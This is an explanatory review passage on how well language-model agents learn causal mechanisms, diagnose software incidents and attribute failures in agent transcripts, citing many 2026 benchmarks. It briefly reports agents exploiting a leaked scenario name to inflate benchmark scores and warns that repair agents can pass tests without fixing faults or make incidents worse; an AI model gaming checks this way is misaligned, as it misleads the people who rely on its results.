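An agent can predict accurately despite having a poor causal model, so a test that checks only predictions can rank the agent with the worse model higher. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to learn how a crystal's properties determine its resonance frequency, then predict the frequency of a second crystal. With only recorded measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly in 92% of worlds with six variables, but its causal graphs had an F1 of 0.47. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and the F1 of its graphs rose to 0.80.

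In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *CausalGame* (2026), agents designed drones and saw damage only on the drones that returned. In one scenario, a working antenna helps the enemy detect the drone, so many survivors have broken antennas. Reinforcing the antenna gets more drones shot down, even though the damage suggests it needs protection. The best of 30 models reached 68% survival, when 78% to 85% was possible, and language-model judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. The judges agreed only moderately on when to give that credit, so the exact share is unreliable.

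Agents that understood the mechanism also tended to produce more reliable designs. Among designs with 75% to 85% survival in the small trial flights, those from agents with correct causal explanations did 3 points better in the final test of 1,000 drones than in the trials. The other designs did 4.5 points worse, which suggests that their agents had partly fitted them to chance results in the trials.

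Some agents succeeded without investigating the drones. In early runs, the game's interface leaked the name of the hidden scenario, and agents that used it gained 18.5 points of survival on average. The designers removed the leak before collecting their main results. An agent that repairs a real system could likewise pass its tests in a way unrelated to the fault.

### Choosing the right experiment

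Several benchmarks examine why agents miss the causal mechanism. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the direct causes of an outcome within a budget. This requires controlled experiments, which vary one candidate cause and hold the others fixed. For example, suppose load affects response time only by lengthening a queue. An agent that sets load first to low and then to high sees slow periods rise from 26% to 74%, and may list load as a direct cause. If it also keeps the queue short in both conditions, slow periods stay at 10%, so load no longer appears to have a direct effect.

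Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data, and it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the data came from controlled experiments and in 9 when it came from uncontrolled ones. When the model had to choose the experiments itself, it rarely ran controlled ones. Increasing its budget 125-fold raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mainly because it tested more candidates.

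Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors across all 13 models to gathering inadequate evidence rather than misreading good evidence. This probably understates problems with interpretation, since an agent that never tests a candidate has no evidence to misread. The drop from 14 to 9 also shows that Sonnet 4.6 often failed to notice that its evidence was unsuitable.

Two changes made agents run controlled experiments. Limiting how much data they could buy at once raised success from 21% to 64%. Given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to do so, and then found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 15 systems without such help.

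Yang and colleagues found that agents often stopped too early. Successful and failed runs both left about half of the intervention budget unused, and the failed runs usually ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Making the agent check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised accuracy from 48% to 60% in four-variable worlds.

In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) had the system list rival hypotheses and run the experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. In the queue example, that would mean changing the queue length. The system needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as the best competing methods. It recovered the exact causal graph for only 31% of simulated gene networks, but it used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

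Classical algorithms remain a strong baseline. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) combined the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions and reached an F1 of 0.43 on the causal graph's arrows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.32. GPT-5.4 scored 0.23, about the same as random graphs (0.24), which did this well because the true graphs had many arrows. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better without interventions (0.36), so experimenting did not help it. Both language models are older than those that lead ACED-REPAIR.

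### What simulated worlds leave out

Unlike the systems engineers work on, ACED's simulated worlds don't change over time and have no measurement error. ACED also assigns the controls' roles at random, so agents can't benefit from knowledge of the field, which engineers rely on heavily. Low scores in ACED-REPAIR may therefore underrate how well agents would do on familiar systems.

In other ways, the simulated worlds are too easy. Every experiment uses a fresh batch of units, and only the final answer affects the score, so an agent loses no points by trying a harmful control on 400 simulated patients. No hospital could allow that on real patients. An agent on a live system has to weigh the information from each experiment against the damage it might do, and ACED-REPAIR does not measure whether agents can do this.

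*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) builds most of its tasks from published laboratory measurements. Agents search for good designs, such as alloys or enzymes, by choosing which to measure, and then deliver a model that ranks designs they have not seen. GPT-6 Astra passed both parts in 72% of trials. Of the 129 failed trials across all agents, 63 passed one part and failed the other, so finding good designs and ranking unseen ones were partly separate skills here too. The tasks don't test causal explanations, and agents can request only experiments that somebody has already run or that a fitted model can simulate. An agent's underlying model may also have seen the published results in training.

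*SREGym* (2026) comes closer to the maintenance agent's situation. It creates 90 failures in a live, production-like software environment, adds minor disturbances that the agent must tell apart from the root cause, and grades the agent's diagnosis separately from its repair.

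## Finding the root cause of a software incident

The agents in ACED could test any setting on a fresh batch of units, but an engineer investigating an outage can rarely run such tests, because a harmful one would affect customers who are already having trouble. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) excludes interventions from its diagnostic agent for this reason. Most incident investigations instead work backwards from the failing system's own records.

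### How a fault spreads

Many web applications consist of dozens of small programs, called services, that send one another requests over a network. In the online shop described earlier, the storefront calls the checkout service, which calls the payments database. Suppose a backup job uses most of the processor on the database's machine. The database slows down, which delays checkout and then the storefront. Monitoring software raises an alert about the storefront, two steps away from the fault. The database may report no errors, since it still answers every query.

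Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, distinguish four kinds of telemetry:

- Metrics are measurements over time, such as processor use, request counts and response times.
- Traces follow a request from service to service, with the duration and status of each call.
- Logs are time-stamped messages that the programs write.
- Events are notices from Kubernetes, the software that places services on machines, for instance that it restarted one.

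In the shop, metrics would show the busy processor, and traces would show checkout spending most of its time waiting for the database. Neither is enough on its own to identify the root cause, because processors are often busy without harm and a slow call can have many causes. The investigator compares the incident with the period before it and ranks the components by how likely each is to be the root cause.

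### Ranking causes with a causal model

CIRCA, a method from 2022, treats a fault as an intervention that nobody ordered. The fault replaces the rule that normally sets one metric and leaves the other rules alone, so finding the root cause means finding the metric whose rule has changed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a causal graph of the metrics from the call graph, with request rates and response times as separate variables.
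2. For each metric, fit a regression on its direct causes, using records from before the incident.
3. During the incident, predict each metric from the current values of its direct causes. The residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted value.
4. Divide each residual by its usual spread (its standard deviation in normal times) and rank the metrics by the result.

The table applies this to the shop. The last two columns are in standard deviations.

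| Response time | Normal rule (ms) | Usual spread around the rule | Value in the incident | Distance from its own average | Distance from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 40 | 5 | 240 | 40 | 40 |
| Checkout | 20 + database | 1 | 261 | 39 | 1 |
| Storefront | 30 + checkout | 1 | 292 | 39 | 1 |

All three services look about equally abnormal compared with their own history, and a small sampling error could rank any of them first. The residuals separate them clearly, because checkout and the storefront are exactly as slow as expected given the slow database, so only the database's rule has changed.

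RCD, also from 2022, doesn't need a call graph. It adds a variable that marks whether each record comes from before or during the incident, then runs a variant of the PC algorithm to find the metrics directly linked to that variable. Checkout's response time differs between the two periods, but the difference disappears after accounting for the database, so RCD drops the link to checkout and keeps the one to the database. To save time, it divides the metrics into small groups, searches each group for candidates and then searches among the candidates. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) describes other methods, most of which estimate a graph of all the metrics and then search it, for example with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages.

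CIRCA can fail even with the right graph. Suppose the storefront stops waiting for checkout after 250 milliseconds and shows the customer an error. Checkout never took that long before the incident, so a regression fitted to normal records predicts almost no errors. The usual spread of the error rate is also close to zero, and dividing by it produces a very large score. CIRCA would then identify the storefront as the root cause, even though its rule hasn't changed. This is the wrong-function problem from the discussion of misspecification, and incidents make it more likely because they push systems into states that normal records don't contain.

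The accuracy of both methods varies greatly between systems. *GALA* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on two demonstration applications with artificial faults. On a shop application with 17 services, CIRCA ranked the true cause first in 67% of cases and RCD in 64%. On a ticket-booking system with 69 services, CIRCA fell to 53% and RCD to 10%, and CIRCA's running time rose from 5 seconds to 36 minutes per case. On more varied cases collected by Bi and colleagues, CIRCA reached 17.8% and RCD 5.9%, about the same as random ranking (5.5%). NSigma, which ignores the graph and ranks metrics by how far they rise above their own average, reached 38.9%.

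Short incidents supply too little data for causal discovery. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) tested PC and three other causal discovery algorithms on incidents with about 30 samples of each metric. All four did worse than picking the components with the largest anomalies. *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* (Buljić, 2026) compared otherwise identical models trained with and without a term that shares information between connected services. The term improved the score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be due to chance. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) found that averaging scores over several systems conceals which method is best on each one, so these averages are a poor guide for an operator choosing a method.

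### Agents that query the telemetry

A language-model agent can investigate an incident without a fitted model of the system. It writes a query, reads the result, forms a hypothesis and writes another query, until it names a cause. Developers of specialised agents usually restrict this process with written procedures, fixed stages or several agents with assigned roles.

Bi and colleagues used RCAtlas, their benchmark of 90 cases from eight public datasets, to test whether those restrictions help. They compared five published agents with three simple harnesses that leave the investigation or the reasoning to the model. The simplest harness gives the model evidence selected by rules, and the model answers in a single call. The second lets the model write database queries, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. The table gives the share of cases in which the first answer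 was a true root cause, averaged over mid-tier models from 2026.

| Method | What directs the investigation | Right first time | Model calls fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model, writing its own code | 77.2% | None |
| SQL agent | The model, writing database queries | 72.8% | None |
| One call | Rules select the evidence, the model reasons | 65.3% | None |
| Flow-of-Action | Written procedures and the model | 53.3% | 51% |
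| RCAgent | The model and fixed expert roles | 49.3% | 35% |
| RCA-Agent | A planner that never sees the data and a code-writing agent that does | 43.3% | 29% |
| DecompRCA | A program picks candidates, the model reranks them | 28.5% | 100% |
| mABC | Several agents that vote | 15.6% | At least 10% |
| Seven methods without a language model | Statistical and causal ranking | 5.9–38.9% | Not applicable |

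The order within the top group is less certain than it looks in the table. Codex ran on only two of the three models, and on GPT-6 Luna, which had the most repeated runs, it scored about the same as the SQL agent (68.9% against 68.5%).

#### The refused connection

One case shows how a fixed procedure can miss the cause. In a demonstration shop, someone misconfigured the inventory service so that its network address led to no running program. The network refused every call from the cart service, so the cart's error rate rose and its logs filled with "Connection refused". The inventory service's traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, so it produced no errors.

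The single-call harness included that message in its evidence package, with counts of 43 before the fault and 609 during it. The model named the inventory service in all three runs. The SQL agent found the failing cart, searched the logs for errors, saw the refusals and then confirmed that the inventory service had stopped receiving requests. Codex wrote its own code to compare every metric before and during the fault, and reached the same answer.

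Flow-of-Action chose a generic procedure with no step for reading logs, and named the cart as the root cause. The voting system, mABC, followed the chain of calls from the alert and examined only the calls that each service received. It also stopped at the cart, because a service that records no calls has no failed calls to inspect. NSigma gives high scores only to metrics that rise, so it ranked the inventory service's collapsing request count second to last among 373 metrics.

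This comparison somewhat favours the simple harnesses. Bi and colleagues had to write Flow-of-Action's procedures themselves, and they withheld the fault type that the original version used to select a procedure, because it would have revealed the answer. Among the published agents, those with fewer prescribed calls weren't consistently more accurate. The single-call harness also beat the published agents even though a program chose its evidence, so the freedom to choose what to examine can't explain the whole gap. Its success fits the approach of *EviRCA* (2026), in which ordinary code extracts the evidence and the language model only reasons about it.

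#### Procedures and knowledge

Gopal and Krishnan separated the effects of procedure and knowledge by giving GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence in every condition. They used cases from OpenRCA, a benchmark that can ask for the faulty component, the reason and the time the fault began. Without a list of rules for telling faults apart, the model solved 11 cases when it had to follow a five-step procedure and 22 when it didn't. This difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Removing only the instruction to prefer the anomaly that started earliest let the model solve 8 more cases. The apparent order of anomalies is unreliable when a fault spreads faster than the metrics are sampled.

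Giving the agents knowledge about faults had a clearer effect. A language model studied earlier incidents with known answers and wrote rules about which patterns point to which faults. On a separate deployment of the same application, these rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%. The share was 19.2% with rules that a model wrote from only the names of faults and metrics. The agents evidently lacked facts about how this system fails. A team can supply these facts without dictating the order of the investigation, but it needs solved incidents to learn them from.

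### The right service with the wrong explanation

An engineer fixing an incident also needs to know how the fault reached customers. For example, if the checkout service is overloading the database further by retrying its requests, turning off retries may be the fastest relief. Yet most benchmarks check only whether the agent named the right service.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 trajectories to see whether agents had also understood how the fault spread. They ran ten combinations of agent and language model on 500 cases from RCABench. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) had introduced that benchmark because older ones were so simple that they probably overstated accuracy. For each case, Lu and colleagues drew a graph of the affected services, with an arrow for each step by which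 the fault spread, and compared it with the graph that the agent reported. They applied the F1 score from causal discovery to the services and the arrows separately:

Node F1 = 2 × (services in both graphs) / (services in the agent's graph + services in the true graph)

Edge F1 = 2 × (arrows in both graphs) / (arrows in the agent's graph + arrows in the true graph)

Suppose the fault spread from the database to checkout and then to the storefront. An agent reports the same three services but draws arrows from the database to both checkout and the storefront. Its Node F1 is 1. Only one of its two arrows is right, so its Edge F1 is 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5.

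The best combination, a general research agent called ThinkDepth.ai running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90% of cases. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the same agent did so in 79%. Among the cases with a correct answer, average Edge F1 was 0.67 for Sonnet and 0.66 for Qwen, and no combination exceeded 0.67. Sonnet found the faulty service more often, but the two models explained how the fault spread about equally well. Some of the shortfall in Edge F1 may come from the reference graphs, since people can disagree about whether a fault passed through an intermediate service, although two reviewers each accepted about 97% of the graphs.

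#### Why the agents were wrong

Lu and colleagues also classified the errors in all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's failed runs. The table shows the most instructive types as a share of each model's failures. A run can contain several types of error.

| Error | Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Read silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Blamed the service with the loudest symptoms | 42% | 33% |
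| Misread which side of a call the data described | 86% | 62% |
| Never tested the claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Never compared the incident with a normal period | 26% | 52% |
| Reported a type of fault that was not among the permitted ones | 82% | 20% |

The refused connection illustrates the first two errors. The inventory service looked healthy because it logged nothing, and the cart looked like the cause because it was logging hundreds of errors. The third error reverses cause and effect. A trace may record a slow call under the caller's name, and an agent that concludes the caller itself is slow will mistake the affected service for the cause.

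Qwen mostly failed to collect the evidence, whereas Sonnet more often collected it but misread it. Longer investigations didn't help. ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen averaged 51 rounds of queries when it failed and 43 when it succeeded.

Lu and colleagues then built DiagGuard, which gives an existing agent an overview of the available data, a checklist before the investigation and a review of its draft answer. It raised accuracy in all 14 settings they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The share of runs with an untested link fell from 57% to 45%. But agents were no less likely to misread which side of a call the data described (12% before and 14% after), so it seems easier to get an agent to look at more evidence than to interpret it correctly.

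#### OpenRCA 2.0

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, found a similar gap across 11 leading language models and 500 cases. They injected the faults themselves, so they could verify each step from the known cause to the symptom. The agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About one in five correct identifications therefore lacked a verified path. The agents found the exact set of root causes, with none missing or added, in only 20.7% of cases. Most of the gap between 20.7% and the accuracy figures in RCAtlas probably reflects this stricter standard, since RCAtlas scores only the first answer and nearly all its cases have a single cause.

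Several people worked on both this study and the trajectory study, so the two are not fully independent. *DataTrace* (2026) also reports lucky guesses, in its case about faults in data-processing pipelines. An agent that reaches a correct answer without a correct path has given only weak evidence that it will get the next incident right.

### Whether a service graph helps

GALA is the strongest published case for guiding agents with a graph. Its current version, GALA+, ranks suspect services twice, once by statistical analysis of their metrics and once by scoring each service from its traces and its place in the call graph. A language model merges the two rankings, and separate agents investigate the top six suspects. If an agent's confidence in its suspect is below 0.6, it examines the neighbouring services in the graph, two at a time, until one appears to be the cause or none remain. A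 final step picks the suspect that best explains the symptoms in the rest of the system.

With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, GALA+ ranked the true cause first in 74% of cases on the shop and 73% on the ticket-booking system. Flow-of-Action reached 48% on both. An agent that chose its own steps reached 44% and 24%, because it tended to stray from the plausible causes. Jha and colleagues also improved on freely exploring agents. In their system, ordinary code selects which service to examine next, while the language model labels each service as an origin, a symptom or healthy, and revises the label when a neighbouring service's label changes. Their score for diagnosing a case correctly in most of its repeated runs rose sevenfold on average.

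At first sight, these results contradict RCAtlas, where the least restricted agents won. There are several reasons to think the conflict is smaller than it looks:

- The free agent in the GALA experiments could only choose from a fixed list of actions, whereas the winning agents in RCAtlas wrote their own queries and code.
- Flow-of-Action appears in both studies and provides a rough common yardstick. GALA+ beat it by about 26 points, and the SQL agent and Codex beat it by 20 and 24.
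- The models differ. Jha and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, exploring freely, already diagnosed 74% of scenarios correctly in most runs. A sevenfold average gain must therefore owe much to weaker models.
- The agents in RCAtlas also had a list of which services call which, and the SQL agent consulted it in the refused-connection case. The studies disagree about whether a program should enforce the graph, and much less about whether the graph is useful.

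Results on RCABench favour giving stronger models more freedom. On 100 of its cases, GALA+ placed the true cause among its top three 62% of the time. On Lu and colleagues' larger sample, three general-purpose agents using Qwen3.5-Plus ranked it first in 78% to 80% of cases. This comparison is also imperfect, because GALA+ used an older model and had to name the exact running copy of a service. GALA+ also tended to do better with stronger models, but unevenly. Its scores on the shop ranged from 56% to 79% across seven models, and it did slightly worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-4.1 mini. In RCAtlas, the SQL agent scored 68.5% with GPT-6 Luna and 84.1% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

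No published experiment has run GALA+ and a coding agent on the same cases with the same strong model, which would settle the question more directly. Until then, a sensible default is to give a capable agent the graph as data and let it depart from the graph when the evidence requires it, because call graphs are often incomplete. In an example from Jha and colleagues, one service calls another only for certain requests, and nobody had recorded the link. A search confined to the graph would never have reached the services beyond that link.

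### Production systems with people in charge

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents in Meta's recommendation and ranking systems. It has assisted with several thousand incidents. A lead agent plans the investigation and sends narrow questions to other agents, which follow diagnostic instructions written by the engineers who own each service. Diviner may recommend a remedy but cannot carry one out. The engineers on duty decide whether and how to act.

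Diviner also keeps the agent from treating missing data as a sign that a service is healthy. Its software sorts every query result into one of a fixed set of outcomes. A valid query that returns no errors counts as evidence that there were none in the service and period it covered. If the query timed out or the agent lacked permission, the result counts as no evidence, and the agent can't use it to rule out a suspected cause.

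Among incidents with a reviewed outcome, Diviner found the exact cause in 45% and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It did best on hardware and network faults (55% exact) and worst on faults from product experiments (25%), where the necessary records of who was in which experiment were often missing. These rates are well below those in RCAtlas, which excluded cases with several faults or no visible evidence of the fault. Diviner's rates are probably a better guide to what to expect from an agent on a large private system.

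In teams that had written their own instructions for Diviner, engineers resolved incidents about 52% faster with its help than without it. But incidents weren't assigned to Diviner at random, and teams may have used it more on easier incidents or when more staff were available, so this figure has the same weakness as the restart logs. In a controlled comparison on past incidents, adding Diviner's harness to the same Claude model raised the score for exact causes by 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20) and halved the time. That comparison can't separate the effect of the engineers' instructions from that of the rest of the harness, but its result is consistent with Gopal and Krishnan's finding that local knowledge helps.

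### What a wrong diagnosis costs when the agent acts

A wrong diagnosis wastes people's time when they choose the remedy, but an agent that applies the remedy itself may make the incident worse. Jha and colleagues describe a flash sale in which extra traffic makes a database run out of memory. The memory error looks like the root cause, but restarting the database wouldn't reduce the traffic. The database would be unavailable during the restart and would then probably run out of memory again.

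A simple calculation shows when an operator should allow automatic repairs. Suppose an agent is right with probability p, a wrong repair adds h minutes to the outage, and an engineer needs c minutes to check the diagnosis and always catches a mistake. Acting without a check is better on average when

(1 − p) × h < c

Suppose the check takes 10 minutes and a wrong repair adds 60. At 87% accuracy, which Codex reached with GPT-6.1 Sol in RCAtlas, wrong repairs add an average of 7.8 minutes, so automatic repair is slightly better. At Diviner's 45%, they add 33 minutes, so the check is worthwhile. If a wrong repair could add 600 minutes, for instance by switching customers to an outdated copy of the database, the agent would need to be right more than 98% of the time for automatic repair to be better. Whether to require the check therefore depends on the repair as well as the agent. An operator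 might let the agent restart a spare server on its own but require approval for anything that changes data.

Operators also can't easily tell in advance whether the agent will diagnose a particular incident correctly. With GPT-6 Luna, the agent got about a third of RCAtlas cases right in some of three runs but not all. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell to 7–8%. An operator can run the agent several times and withhold automatic repair when the answers differ, but this misses errors that the agent repeats in every run. The single-call harness with Luna got 26% of cases wrong in every run.

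A repair is also an experiment, as in ACED, and its result can be evidence against the diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues describe engineers who undo a recent software change and find that the service doesn't recover, which weakens the claim that the change was the only cause. An agent that ignores such a result and moves on to its next repair adds its own actions to the possible causes. If one of those repairs was a restart, it may also have erased the memory contents that would have identified the original fault. Investigators then have to explain both the incident and the agent's part in it, which requires attributing errors to particular steps in the agent's run.

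## Attributing an agent's failure by reading the transcript

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, in which an agent made an incident worse or got a task wrong. Developers use the answer to decide what to repair, such as one agent's instructions or a tool's description. Most methods give the transcript to a language model, called the judge, and ask it to name the step.

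### The decisive step

A failed run usually contains several errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection of 148 annotated agent transcripts with 841 errors, more than five per run. Many errors do no lasting harm because the agents notice and correct them. Attribution therefore usually targets the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failed run into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, write it as

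t* = min { t : Z(τₜ) = 1 }

τₜ is the run we get by keeping everything before step t, replacing the action at t with a correct one, and letting the agents continue. Z is 1 if that run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that appeared on both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table containing one of the rankings. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table and counted five shared films instead of six. The team gave five as its final answer at step 19. Correcting step 19 would also have produced a success, as correcting a wrong final answer nearly always does, so the definition of the decisive step needs the word "earliest". Step 12 contained no error, so step 16 is the decisive step.

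The definition fits failures by omission less well because there is no wrong action to correct. When an agent never makes a required change to a database, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels the point where the agent gave up. People can also disagree about which of several errors was the cause.

The decisive step is defined by a counterfactual, but reading the transcript cannot show whether that counterfactual is true, so the judge's answer is an untested prediction. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Broke the System?* that their judge does not carry out the correction and only approximates its effect by reasoning over the log. The alternative is to run the experiment, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) does by scoring a diagnosis on the outcome of a replay instead of a human label.

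### The first benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. A program designed the teams behind 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and average about 52 steps.

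The benchmark came with three ways of presenting a transcript to the judge:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole transcript and names the agent and step in one answer.
- Step by step: the judge sees the transcript grow by one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers decisive.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

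On a 52-step transcript, binary search takes about six model calls, while the step-by-step protocol can take 52. The step-by-step judge also has to evaluate each action before seeing its result.

In 2025, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Picking a step at random succeeds in about 16% of the short transcripts and 6% of the long ones, or 13% overall. Even the best method was therefore barely better than chance at finding the step, though these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

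### Newer models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), apparently using the step-by-step protocol. The last row of the table gives the best result in each column among seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Judge | Right step, short | Right step, long | Right agent, short | Right agent, long |
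|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Best small model | 22.2% | 10.7% | 41.3% | 60.7% |

Zheng and colleagues don't state how many transcripts they tested, but every percentage for short transcripts is a multiple of 1/63 and every percentage for long ones a multiple of 1/28. This suggests they tested 63 short and 28 long transcripts, about half of the benchmark, and used the rest for training. GPT-5.6 Terra would have found the step in 33 of the 63 short transcripts (95% confidence interval roughly 40% to 64%). Claude Opus 4.8 would have found it in 11 of the 28 long ones (24% to 58%), one more than either Opus 5 or Terra. These samples are too small to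 rank the leading models against one another. The long transcripts averaged only 29 steps, so the test may also have left out the longest and hardest ones.

The counts are large enough to distinguish the leading models from the small ones. Zheng and colleagues write that the closed models only modestly outperform much smaller ones on long transcripts, but Opus 4.8 found 11 steps there and the best small model found 3. Across both sets, Terra found 43 of 91 steps, or 47%, which is about three times the 2025 figure but still less than half. The test did not include the GPT-6 models.

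Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long transcripts and the right step in only 10. The agent's name may be enough for a developer who plans to rewrite that agent's instructions, but an investigator looking for the decision that went wrong needs the step.

Scores for naming agents also depend heavily on the metric. Aegis, another benchmark, asks for every faulty agent in a conversation. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2% on a metric that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When the answer had to match the full set of faulty agents exactly, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

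### What small models encode but don't report

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the small models failed because they lacked the relevant information. When a language model reads a transcript, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every piece of text. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell the labelled step from the others. They then used the probe to score every step in a new transcript and picked the one with the highest score.

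On short transcripts, the probes found the right step in 37% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 24% for the best of three prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 48% and 14%. On long transcripts, the probes found the right step in 18% to 29% of cases, compared with 4% to 18% for the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but don't output it.

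The hidden states clearly contain information about which step people labelled, but this is weaker evidence that the models had worked out the cause. The probe was trained on labelled transcripts, which the prompted model never saw, and it may have learned which kinds of step tend to carry the label. Xu and Gao tested that possibility on 320 failures from the AFTraj benchmark that agents had made on their own. A classifier given each turn's position, length, speaker role and formatting, but not its words, picked the labelled turn 63% of the time. Zheng and colleagues report no such control. They also trained a separate probe at two places in every layer, which makes 56 probes for Qwen2.5-7B, and don't say how they chose among them. If they chose by test score, their results are too high.

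A second experiment, called grafting, altered the models' internal computation. It found the attention heads (components that determine which earlier text influences the next word) that concentrated on the labelled step in the training transcripts. In a new transcript, the method chose a step by a vote among these heads and added that step to the signal of the heads that write the answer. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompt for all seven models on both sets, rising, for example, from 24% to 38% for the smallest Qwen model on short transcripts.

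Grafting shows that the information can reach the output. But the labels determined which heads voted, and the vote largely determined the answer, so grafting is close to training a second classifier and having the model output its answer. Neither experiment covered a model above 7 billion parameters, and the gap may be smaller in models that already name the step half the time. A probe is also less useful to an overseer than a judge that explains its answer, because a probe returns a step number without a reason that anyone could check.

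### Turning the transcript into a graph first

A transcript lists steps in the order they happened, but an error spreads to later steps that use the faulty result. In the film example, step 16 depended on step 12, regardless of what the agents did in between. Several methods therefore have a language model map these dependencies before it names the step at fault.

CHIEF, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, works in four stages:

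1. Divide the run into subtasks, and summarise each agent's part in a subtask as an observation, a thought, an action and a result.
2. Draw arrows between subtasks, between agents and between steps, for instance where one step uses a value that another produced.
3. Write down what each subtask should have achieved, then work backwards through the subtasks that fell short to the agents and steps involved.
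4. For each suspect step, check whether the error came from an earlier step and whether the agents later corrected it.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, CHIEF found the right step in 52.0% of short transcripts and 29.3% of long ones, compared with 13.5% and 5.2% for a judge that read everything at once. The graph alone accounts for only part of the gain. When the judge received the graph without stages 3 and 4, it found the right step in 24.6% of short transcripts and 19.0% of long ones, and its accuracy at naming the agent in long transcripts fell from 50% to 38%.

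In these tests, CHIEF had the advantage of a judge that knew the correct answer to each task and could consult worked human solutions to similar questions. An operator investigating a new kind of failure may have neither. Without the correct answers, CHIEF's accuracy on short transcripts was 45.6%. Jin and colleagues later ran CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash and got 39.8% and 24.1%. In the original comparison, only one method did better than CHIEF on long transcripts. It reached 41.4% by re-running each task many times, and used about eight times as many tokens.

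*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) comes closer to the counterfactual definition, but only in simulation. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one if a language model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. To test a suspected step, it corrects all the steps up to that point, leaves the later steps unchanged, and has a language model predict the final answer. The step scores higher as a possible cause of the failure if these corrections bring the predicted answer closer to the true one.

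This differs from the counterfactual in the definition, because the agents would have taken different later steps after a correction. Averaged over six models, DCFA found 44.8% of the steps in short transcripts and 20.7% in long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best competing method. The simulated corrections added only 1.9 and 3.4 percentage points to these results, about two transcripts in each set, and raised the running time from 32 to 300 seconds.

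DeFA, the method behind the film example, builds two graphs. For the first, a language model infers rules from the message format, and a program applies them to link each tool request to its result and each delegated job to its execution. The language model then adds an arrow wherever a step uses content from an earlier one. The second graph traces where each suspicious step's error came from and how later steps passed it on. Tested with three models, DeFA found the right step in 48.9% to 52.7% of all 184 transcripts, compared with 39.1% to 43.5% for the best of seven other methods.

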